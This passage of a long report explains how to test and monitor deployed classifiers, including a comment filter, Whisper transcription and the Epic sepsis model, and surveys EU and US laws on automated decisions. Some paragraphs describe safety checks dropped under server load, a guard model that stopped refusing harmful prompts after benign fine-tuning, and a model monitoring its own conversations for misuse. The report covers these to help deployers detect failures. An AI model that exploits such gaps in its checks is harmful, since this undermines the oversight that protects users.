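| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 |

Both versions are 99.4% accurate, but their decisions differ on 80 comments. At 5 million comments a day, that is 40,000 different decisions.

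McNemar's test, the one used for name swaps, does not detect this because it checks only whether the differences favour one side. With 40 on each side, the statistic is (|40 − 40| − 1)² / 80, or about 0.01, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. It would also be below 3.84 with 4,000 on each side. The result is correct in giving no evidence that one version is more accurate, but the test doesn't measure how much the decisions changed.

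One could object that flips don't matter if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Any improvement requires some flips, and many affect borderline comments that people would also disagree about. The objection fails if the new mistakes fall on different people. Suppose all 80 flips concern harmless comments, and the dialect speakers from the earlier example wrote 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones:

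| Writers | Harmless comments | Wrongly removed by old version only | By new version only | By both | Old false positive rate | New false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 990 | 5 | 25 | 9 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Everyone else | 8,910 | 35 | 15 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The update would wrongly remove about 10,000 more comments a day from the dialect speakers and about 10,000 fewer from everyone else. McNemar's test detects this when the site applies it to the dialect speakers alone, with a statistic of (|5 − 25| − 1)² / 30, or about 12.

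Flips are also an efficient way to measure small improvements, because with only two labels, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. The site can have people label a sample of 1,000 from one day's 40,000 flips, which takes less than six hours. If the new version is right on 55% of them, it makes about 4,000 fewer mistakes a day than the old one, with a margin of error of roughly 2,500. In the test of 10,000 comments, the same advantage would mean the new version was right on 44 flips and the old one on 36, a difference that could easily be chance.

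### A procedure for each change

1. Pin the version. Record the exact model file, its precision, the software that runs it, the prompt and the threshold. With a rented model, request a numbered version if the vendor offers one.
2. Keep a fixed set of labelled comments that nobody uses for training or for choosing thresholds. It should include enough comments from each group and extra ones that score near the threshold.
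3. Run the old version twice to see how many decisions change by themselves. Then run the old and new versions side by side through the whole pipeline.
4. Count the flips in each direction for each group, and compare them with limits set in advance. A limit on new mistakes makes more sense than a limit on all flips, which would also block improvements. If the site allows new wrongful removals on at most 0.5% of any group's harmless comments, the update in the example fails, because the figure for dialect speakers is 2.5%.
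5. Read the comments that flipped. At 20 seconds each, 80 comments take about 27 minutes, and a pattern such as a misread slang word may be obvious.
6. If the new version passes, keep the old one available so that the site can switch back.

For a rented model, the site should also repeat the fixed test every week, even if the vendor has announced no changes. Since the test comments stay the same, any change in the results beyond the usual variation must come from the model or the software around it.

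## Finding failures that raise no alarm

Repeating a fixed test every week shows whether the filter still gives the same answers to the same comments, but not whether people now write different comments or whether some comments no longer reach the filter. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much because it checks for crashes, error messages and slow responses, and a silent failure may not cause any of these.

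### How silent failures start

Drift usually builds up slowly. Suppose commenters adopt an insult that wasn't in the filter's training data. Comments containing it get low scores and stay up, so removals fall, just as they would if commenters had become more polite.

Drift can also be sudden. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how often a model warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. A hospital could not tell from the count alone whether its patients had become sicker or its model less accurate.

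A format change elsewhere in the pipeline can suddenly do more damage than a year of drift. Suppose the news site releases a new app that sends the comment's text in a renamed field. The filter's software still reads the old field, so it passes an empty text to the model, which gives it a low score. If 30% of comments come from the app, recall falls from 90% to 63%.

The length limit can cause failures long after launch. If an engineer puts the previous comment before each new one for context, a long previous comment may fill all 512 tokens. The model then scores only text that the site has already checked. The site can detect this by counting the inputs that reach the limit exactly. It could split long texts into pieces and act on the highest score, but four pieces with a false positive rate of 0.5% each could give a harmless comment a 2% chance of removal.

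### Checks that go missing under load

A busy server may drop a safety check or return its result too late. *Where Live AI Apps Break* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) describes load tests from Project Iris, a joint project of Reflection AI and the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models. With 64 simultaneous users and the server's standard memory cleanup, 18.38% of the safety checks went missing. None went missing in a six-hour test that used a setting to protect the checks' memory, during which the server produced 59.95 million tokens.

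If the comment filter lost the same share of its checks and the software treated a missing score as harmless, 919,000 comments a day would go up unchecked. Recall would fall from 90% to 73.5%, and the number of abusive comments left up would rise from 5,000 to about 13,300. The site can easily find this failure by comparing the number of comments posted with the number of scores in the log, and by testing the pipeline at the traffic of its busiest hour.

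Server load can also change a model's answers. A busy server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) retested 55 cases in which a change of batch seemed to have altered whether a chat model refused. The answer flipped again in 22 of them, and in none when the server used a mode that removes the effect of batching. The 55 cases were chosen because they looked unstable, and a separate test found no overall effect. For a comment filter, batching probably matters only for comments that score very close to the threshold.

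Some operators skip checks on purpose. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calls a guardrail "a tax on every request" because each check adds delay and cost. Output checks are especially awkward, since the software may have to hold back the model's text until the check finishes.

### Decisions nobody follows up

Deployers rarely learn whether the cases they rejected should have been rejected, and retraining can make this worse. If the news site retrains its filter only on moderators' decisions, all the new examples come from the queue of doubtful comments, so retraining doesn't correct the filter for removing harmless comments that it scored at 0.97.

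The remedy is to follow up a few rejected cases chosen at random. This is easy for a comment filter, because a person can judge a removed comment without putting it back. A bank can release some of the payments it blocked, but it loses money on the fraudulent ones. Suppose it blocks 1,500 payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent and would cost it $500 each. Releasing a random 1% would let through 15 payments, about five of them fraudulent, for a loss of about $2,500 a day. After a month, the bank could estimate the share of blocked payments that are honest to within about 4 percentage points. Phoning the customers would be cheaper, although a fraudster who has taken over an account might answer.

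### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

Whisper is OpenAI's open-weight speech-to-text model, and its large versions have about 1.5 billion parameters. Companies use it to transcribe calls, meetings and medical conversations. Its transcripts sometimes contain fluent sentences that nobody spoke, and a classifier that processes the transcript next cannot recognise them.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each recording twice, because invented text tended to differ between runs, and checked the suspicious transcripts by hand. They confirmed invented passages in the transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%). Of these, 38% were harmful because they added, for example, violence, a false medical condition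 or a made-up name. In one case, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and the transcript added a "blood-soaked stroller". The comparison would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate may be higher.

Whisper's transcripts contained invented passages more often for people who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do. A test on fluent speakers would therefore have understated the risk to the people most affected.

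Newer versions of Whisper still have this problem. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, September 2026) reported that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of an empty room and 97.0% of 600 music clips. People were still downloading the model about 4.6 million times a month. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3% for recordings without speech. These rates can't be compared with the 1.4%, which comes from recordings of people talking.

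The choice of test audio can hide the problem almost completely. When Zolkepli searched existing collections for obvious failures, the rate was 54.7% in noisy YouTube clips, 0.41% in podcast and YouTube clips already cut to the spoken parts, and 0.01% in carefully recorded reading. A call centre should test on its own calls, including the hold music.

Changing server software can bring the problem back. Whisper's own program has several settings that suppress text when there is probably no speech. vLLM, a program for running models at high volume, doesn't offer them, so a company that switches to vLLM for speed loses those safeguards and gets no error message.

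Several fixes partly work. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases Whisper most often invents, so that software can find and remove them. This kind of filter can also delete a "thank you" that somebody really said. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's internal activity and cut the hallucination rate on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

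Training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can replace one silent failure, invented words, with another, missed speech. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, produced words for only 16.7% of the empty-room recordings, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people spoke, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by adding training recordings of people saying the commonly invented phrases. The best of these models produced words for 2.4% of the empty-room recordings and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

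### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, far simpler than any text encoder. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on their own hospital's patients. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reported that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%, so about seven out of eight alerts were false.

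Epic disputed the findings. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but defines sepsis differently, using billing codes. The researchers considered this definition too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its high scores came after a doctor had already begun to treat an infection. A test that ignores this timing gives the model credit for flagging cases that doctors already suspect.

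Later studies generally support the critics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

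Epic released a second version in 2022 that fixes some of these faults and that hospitals can adapt to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version is clearly better, but according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

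The 60% detection rate leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If the model can't warn anyone about them, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The threshold needed to reach 60% also ranged from 14 to 37 on a 0-to-100 scale. If Michigan, which needed 14, had copied another hospital's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases, and its staff would have noticed only a welcome drop in alerts.

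### How much labelling reveals a fall in recall

Suppose new slang lowers the comment filter's recall from 90% to 80%, while everything else stays the same.

| What the site could measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed a day | 69,750 | 64,750 |
| Precision of the removals | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Abusive share of the comments left up | 0.10% | 0.20% |

The first two figures barely move, so a site that checks only removed comments will probably notice nothing. The third figure doubles, but it is hard to measure because few of the comments left up are abusive. In a random sample of 8,000 comments left up, a tester would expect about 8 misses before the change and 16 after it. If the site raises an alarm at 13 or more misses, it will detect the fall about 82% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 7% of samples when nothing has changed.

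Labelling the sample takes eight days at 1,000 labels a day, and in that time the filter misses 40,000 more abusive comments than before. A rise in wrongful removals is much easier to detect. If the false positive rate doubled, precision would fall to 47.6%, and about 50 labelled removals would be enough to detect the fall with 80% probability.

Sampling by score finds misses sooner. In the earlier example, 250,000 of the comments left up had middling scores. These included 4,000 of the 5,000 misses, so 1.6% of the comments in this band were misses. If misses double at every score, that rate rises to about 3.2%. A sample of 500 comments from the band has the same 8 expected misses before the change and about 16 after it, so half a day of labelling replaces eight days.

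This works only if the new misses get middling scores. If the model doesn't recognise the slang, the new misses may all be among the 4.68 million comments with very low scores. Misses in that band would rise from 1,000 to 6,000 a day, and detecting the increase would take about 3,500 labels from the band. The site should therefore split its 1,000 daily labels equally between the middling and very low bands. It would then detect the increase within a day if the new misses get middling scores and within a week if they get very low ones, in both cases at least as fast as with a plain random sample.

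No random sample of practical size will find failures that affect one comment in a million. Labellers can also miss new slang if they, like the model, haven't been taught what it means.

### Drift statistics

Drift statistics need no labels. They compare the model's current inputs or scores with those from an earlier period when it worked well. A common one, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index, or PSI. The site divides the scores into bands and calculates:

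PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the share of comments in band i in the earlier period, and a_i is the share now. A PSI below 0.1 usually counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

| Score band | Earlier share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.6% | 88.0% | 0.0035 |
| Middling | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.0347 |
| High enough to remove | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.0021 |

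The total is 0.040, which counts as stable even though the middle band has doubled and the moderators' queue may have doubled with it. The usual limits suit credit scores, which are spread fairly evenly over the bands. A comment filter needs tighter limits, which the site can set by calculating how much the PSI normally varies from week to week.

Tighter limits would still not detect the new slang. When recall falls from 90% to 80%, only 5,000 of the 5 million comments move from "removed" to "left up", so the PSI calculated from those two bands is below 0.0001.

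The index is better at catching broken inputs, provided the site applies it to the inputs rather than the scores. When the new app sends 30% of comments to the filter as empty texts, the PSI of the scores is only about 0.007, because most comments had low scores anyway. The PSI of the share of empty texts, which might rise from 0.1% to 30%, is about 1.8. The length, language and source of each comment are also worth tracking this way. A high PSI may still be harmless, since an election, for example, can change what everyone writes about without making the filter any worse.

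### Planted cases, second models and appeals

A planted case is a test comment with a known answer that the site sends through the live pipeline, hidden from readers. Suppose the site sends the same 100 abusive comments every hour and the filter normally catches 90. A classifier should give the same text the same score, so even a drop to 88 should be investigated. If the server were dropping 18% of its checks, the count would be about 74. The site should send planted cases through every app and at the busiest times, or it will miss faults that occur only in one app or under heavy traffic. Planted cases can't reveal drift, because they stay the same while the real comments change.

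A second model can run on the real comments in parallel, without affecting any decisions. People then label a sample of the cases where the two models disagree. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study kept the old model running silently after they switched, which let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients. For the comment filter, a second check of every comment with Jev would cost about $21 a day.

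*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) shows that even an imperfect second check can be valuable. Anthropic now has its Claude models assess each conversation for misuse right after they respond. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another model, so it doesn't account for harm that both models miss. Similarly, a second comment filter trained on the same old comments as the first would probably miss the same new slang.

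Appeals and reader reports reveal mistakes through the people they affect. If 2% of the writers of wrongly removed comments appeal, the site gets about 500 examples a day without searching for them. Appeals don't reveal missed abuse, which the site hears about only if a reader reports it. The sample of appeals also depends on who complains. In the earlier example, dialect speakers wrote 28% of the wrongly removed comments. If they appealed half as often as everyone else, they would account for only 16% of the appeals. And people can't appeal a decision they don't know about, such as a rejection that looks like an ordinary lack of interest from an employer.

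### Letting cases through or blocking them when a check fails

Somebody should deliberately choose how the software handles comments that get no score. A system "fails open" if it lets such cases through and "fails closed" if it blocks them. The software in Delaunay's audit failed open, which let many attacks through.

Suppose 2% of the day's checks time out, which affects 100,000 comments, 1,000 of them abusive. If the site lets them all through, it publishes about 900 abusive comments that the filter would have caught, which adds 900 units of harm. If it blocks them all, it blocks about 98,500 harmless comments that the filter would have left up. At four units each, that adds 394,000 units of harm, more than 400 times as much.

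For a classifier that guards a chat model against requests for help with biological weapons, however, blocking unchecked requests may be the better choice. If one request in a million is dangerous, blocking is better when letting a dangerous request through is more than a million times as bad as refusing an honest one. That is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands.

Both calculations assume that checks fail at random. If someone discovers that very long comments cause a timeout, most of the unchecked comments could soon be abusive. The best rule is therefore often to hold the case, try again, and use a simpler backup model or a person if the second attempt fails. Posting a comment a minute late does little harm, but a card payment can't wait that long, so a bank might approve small payments and decline large ones when a check fails.

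Blocking is also easier to notice. If no comments appear on the site, users complain within minutes, whereas a filter that lets everything through can go unnoticed for weeks. A site that fails open should at least have an alarm for the number of missing scores.

### Whether human reviewers catch the rest

Human review, which deployers often cite as the safeguard against all these failures, can catch mistakes only in the cases people see. Even 35 moderators see only 1% of the comments, and the model selects which ones, so the mistakes it makes with high confidence never reach them.

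Reviewers also tend to defer to the system's suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to about 45%.

People are also less attentive when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a random sample of passed comments is even more monotonous when only one in a thousand is abusive.

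A model can also raise too many false alarms. If seven out of eight sepsis alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses an alert without looking is usually right, and may also dismiss the one that is real. Human review works best between these extremes, on cases that are uncertain and few enough for people to take their time.

The site can make its moderators more independent by hiding the model's score and suggestion until they have decided. To measure how much they defer to the model, it can plant comments with known answers in the queue and attach a wrong suggestion to some of them. This is a better test than counting how often moderators overrule suggestions, because a low rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking. With 30 planted comments per shift, the test would take each moderator ten minutes a day. If moderators give the wrong answer far more often when they see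 a wrong suggestion than when they see the comment alone, the site should stop showing suggestions.

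## What the law requires of those who build and use automated classifiers

Some rules for AI models depend on how much computation went into training the model, which is a rough measure of its size. Others apply to models of any size and depend on what the model is used for, such as screening job applicants. Most pipeline models are too small for the rules on computation to matter, so the legal duties of the people who build and use them come mainly from how the models are used. Several of the main laws changed in 2026, and new rules in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027.

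### Training computation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

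For most language models, the guidelines allow a quick estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An encoder with 100 million parameters and 100 billion training tokens, about the scale of the original BERT, needs 6 × 10^8 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^19 operations, about 1/1,700 of the 10^23 line. A model with 9 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (9 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 8.1 × 10^23 operations, about eight times the 10^23 line but 8% of the 10^25 line. Its developer would have to train it on about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

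Whether a model is above the threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with only 600 million parameters is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but is below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

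A model can also pass the 10^23 line and still be too narrow to count. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, so Whisper is probably excluded. A fine-tuned comment classifier is excluded too, since it does one task and generates no text. It is less clear whether decision models count. Microsoft's is built on a 9-billion-parameter language model but returns only probabilities, which suggests that it doesn't qualify. However, it can answer questions about almost any text, and under the guidelines a model that fails the test can still count in exceptional cases if it is general enough.

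Developers of general-purpose models have had four main duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can impose fines for breaches from 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

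Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. These are the duties that would help a deployer most. Some models that people call open are not exempt, because their licences ban commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences, which have required such permission above 700 million monthly users, appear not to qualify.

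Under the AI Act's rules on computation, developers must evaluate a model, test it against adversarial inputs and report serious incidents only if training it took more than 10^25 operations. No small model comes near that threshold, so these rules don't require anyone to test one.

### When modifying a model brings new duties

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model with 9 billion parameters, a third is 2.7 × 10^23 operations, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. At 100 tokens per comment, the news site's 5 million daily comments come to 500 million tokens, so the site would need more than 27 years of comments to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled comments in three passes would take about 1.6 × 10^17 operations, less than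 a millionth of the threshold.

If the site doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 operations. The site could train a model with 9 billion parameters on about 620 billion tokens before reaching that limit. Even a company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

The Commission chose the limit because it expects that much additional training to change a model significantly. But much less training can do the same. The guard model, for example, stopped refusing harmful prompts after it was fine-tuned on harmless instructions. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned model needs a new safety test.

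### High-risk uses under the AI Act

Whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends on how it is used. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. Of the three pipelines compared earlier, only the job application screen counts as high-risk. The Act makes an exception for financial fraud detection and does not list comment moderation.

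Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, make it log events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also make the system suitably accurate and resistant to manipulated inputs, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no maximum error rate. For most of the listed uses, the provider judges its own compliance, with no outside inspection before launch.

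Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private companies, including lenders that use AI to evaluate borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before first using it.

A provider can avoid these duties if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by type, and poses no significant risk. The provider must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it would not cover a model that ranks applicants by their personal qualities.

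These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which could include a sepsis alert, they start on 2 August 2028.

The amended rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempt systems already in use by then until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on new data would count as a significant design change.

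The amendments also make bias testing easier by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as commenters' ethnic origin, to find and correct bias that could harm people's rights. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the deployer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The news site could ask volunteers about their ethnic background under this rule when it tests its filter on dialects, but it is not required to.

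### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

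The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on 7 December 2023 that a company can be making decisions even if it only supplies scores. For years, such companies had been able to argue otherwise. The case (C-634/21) concerned the German credit agency Schufa. After a bank refused someone a loan, the person asked Schufa to explain the score it had given the bank. Schufa disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the decisions.

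The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the law would have had a gap, because the bank made the formal decision but couldn't explain the score, and Schufa, which could, would not have had to. In February 2025, the court added in another case, C-203/22, that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated decision about them was made, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

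A vendor of résumé-scoring software could be in Schufa's position, even if a recruiter formally rejects each applicant. The court did not say how often a vendor's customer may depart from a score before the score no longer counts as the decision. According to the German court that referred the Schufa case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. An employer can check its own logs to see how often recruiters reject low-scoring applicants. If they reject 98 of every 100, the employer and its vendor should assume that Article 22 applies.

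Removing a single comment is probably too minor for Article 22 to apply, but permanently closing the account of someone who earns a living on the site might be covered. The article does not require measuring error rates. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on one of the exceptions.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

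For content moderation, the main EU law is the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires services that carry or host other people's content to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they moderate automatically, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from reporting. A hosting service must also give people a reason when it removes their content, and say whether it used automated means.

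The Act doesn't define the error rate, and different definitions can give very different figures. In the earlier example of one day's comments, the filter was wrong in 0.6% of all its decisions but in 35.5% of its removals. The second figure is far more informative to someone whose comment was removed.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have stricter duties. They must report twice a year and give the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but poorly in Maltese. They must also assess the risks of their services and pay for an independent audit every year. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes these risk assessments and audits the starting point when AI systems built into such platforms are assessed under the AI Act.

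The news site may be exempt from some of these requirements. According to the DSA's introduction, a newspaper's comment section can be a minor feature of its main service, in which case the site is not an "online platform". It would then not have to offer an internal complaints procedure or commission audits. But it would probably still be a hosting service, and would have to report its filter's error rate.

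### Hiring tools in New York City

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so cities and states have written their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit and candidates have received notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit found the enforcement "ineffective".

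The law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law may therefore not apply to an employer who says that the score is one consideration among several.

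The audit compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer in the earlier fairness example would publish its ratio of 0.70 and could keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use that figure in a discrimination case. Like a name-swap test, the audit doesn't have to show that the tool picks good candidates.

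### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI, in 2024, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, such as hiring decisions. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

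Colorado's old law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes this duty. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law also drops the annual impact assessments, but companies that build or use the tools must still make disclosures and keep records. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. An employer therefore won't have to find out whether its tool is biased, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to the decisions.

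### California's two sets of rules

California regulates automated decisions through both privacy law and employment law. The privacy rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025) says that businesses that make such decisions automatically must comply from 1 January 2027. They must notify people before using an automated tool, and people can ask how it works and, in many cases, opt out. Separate rules on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must send the agency a summary of their assessments by 1 April 2028.

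The privacy rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a decision falls outside them only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that relies on this exception should be able to show that its reviewers disagree with the model in practice. Planting cases with deliberately wrong suggestions, as described earlier for moderators, would provide some evidence.

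California's employment rules, issued by its Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025. They make clear that the state's ban on job discrimination covers automated tools, and they require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. They don't require bias tests, but when an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how recently and how well. This gives employers a reason to test thoroughly and keep their tests up to date.

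### Bank guidance after SR 11-7

Banks have been an exception to the light testing of small models because of the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the two other federal bank regulators adopted the same text. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, how closely a bank manages its models should depend on the bank's size and complexity and the risk its models pose.

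RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors can still object when poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. Large banks also have reason to keep testing, since a bad credit model loses them money. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI models, so more changes may follow.

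### Whether duties should follow the use

The best argument for rules based on use is that the harm from a mistake depends on the decision being made. Under a size limit, the comment filter and the job application screen would face the same rules if they ran on the same encoder, even though the screen did far more harm in the earlier comparison. The party that chooses the use also knows the threshold, the base rate and the people affected, all of which are needed to calculate how many wrongful rejections to expect.

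Rules based on how a model is used can leave its original developer without duties, even though the developer knows the most about the training data and is in the best position to fix a fault in a model that many employers share. Each employer then has to find the fault on its own.

The AI Act partly addresses this objection. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Once the high-risk rules apply, an original provider that refuses can be fined. But it can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

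Article 25 also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Size therefore matters here, because it affects whether a model counts as general-purpose. An employer who builds a screening tool on a free encoder with 100 million parameters takes on every duty of a provider and may have only the model card to work from.

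The exemption makes sense because someone who uploads a free model can't foresee every use, and many would stop uploading if they were responsible for all of them. But disclosing known faults takes little effort. A sensible division of duties would leave testing to whoever chooses the use and require every developer, including those who give their models away, to disclose the faults they know about.

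### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who must test | What must be published | Does the model's size matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
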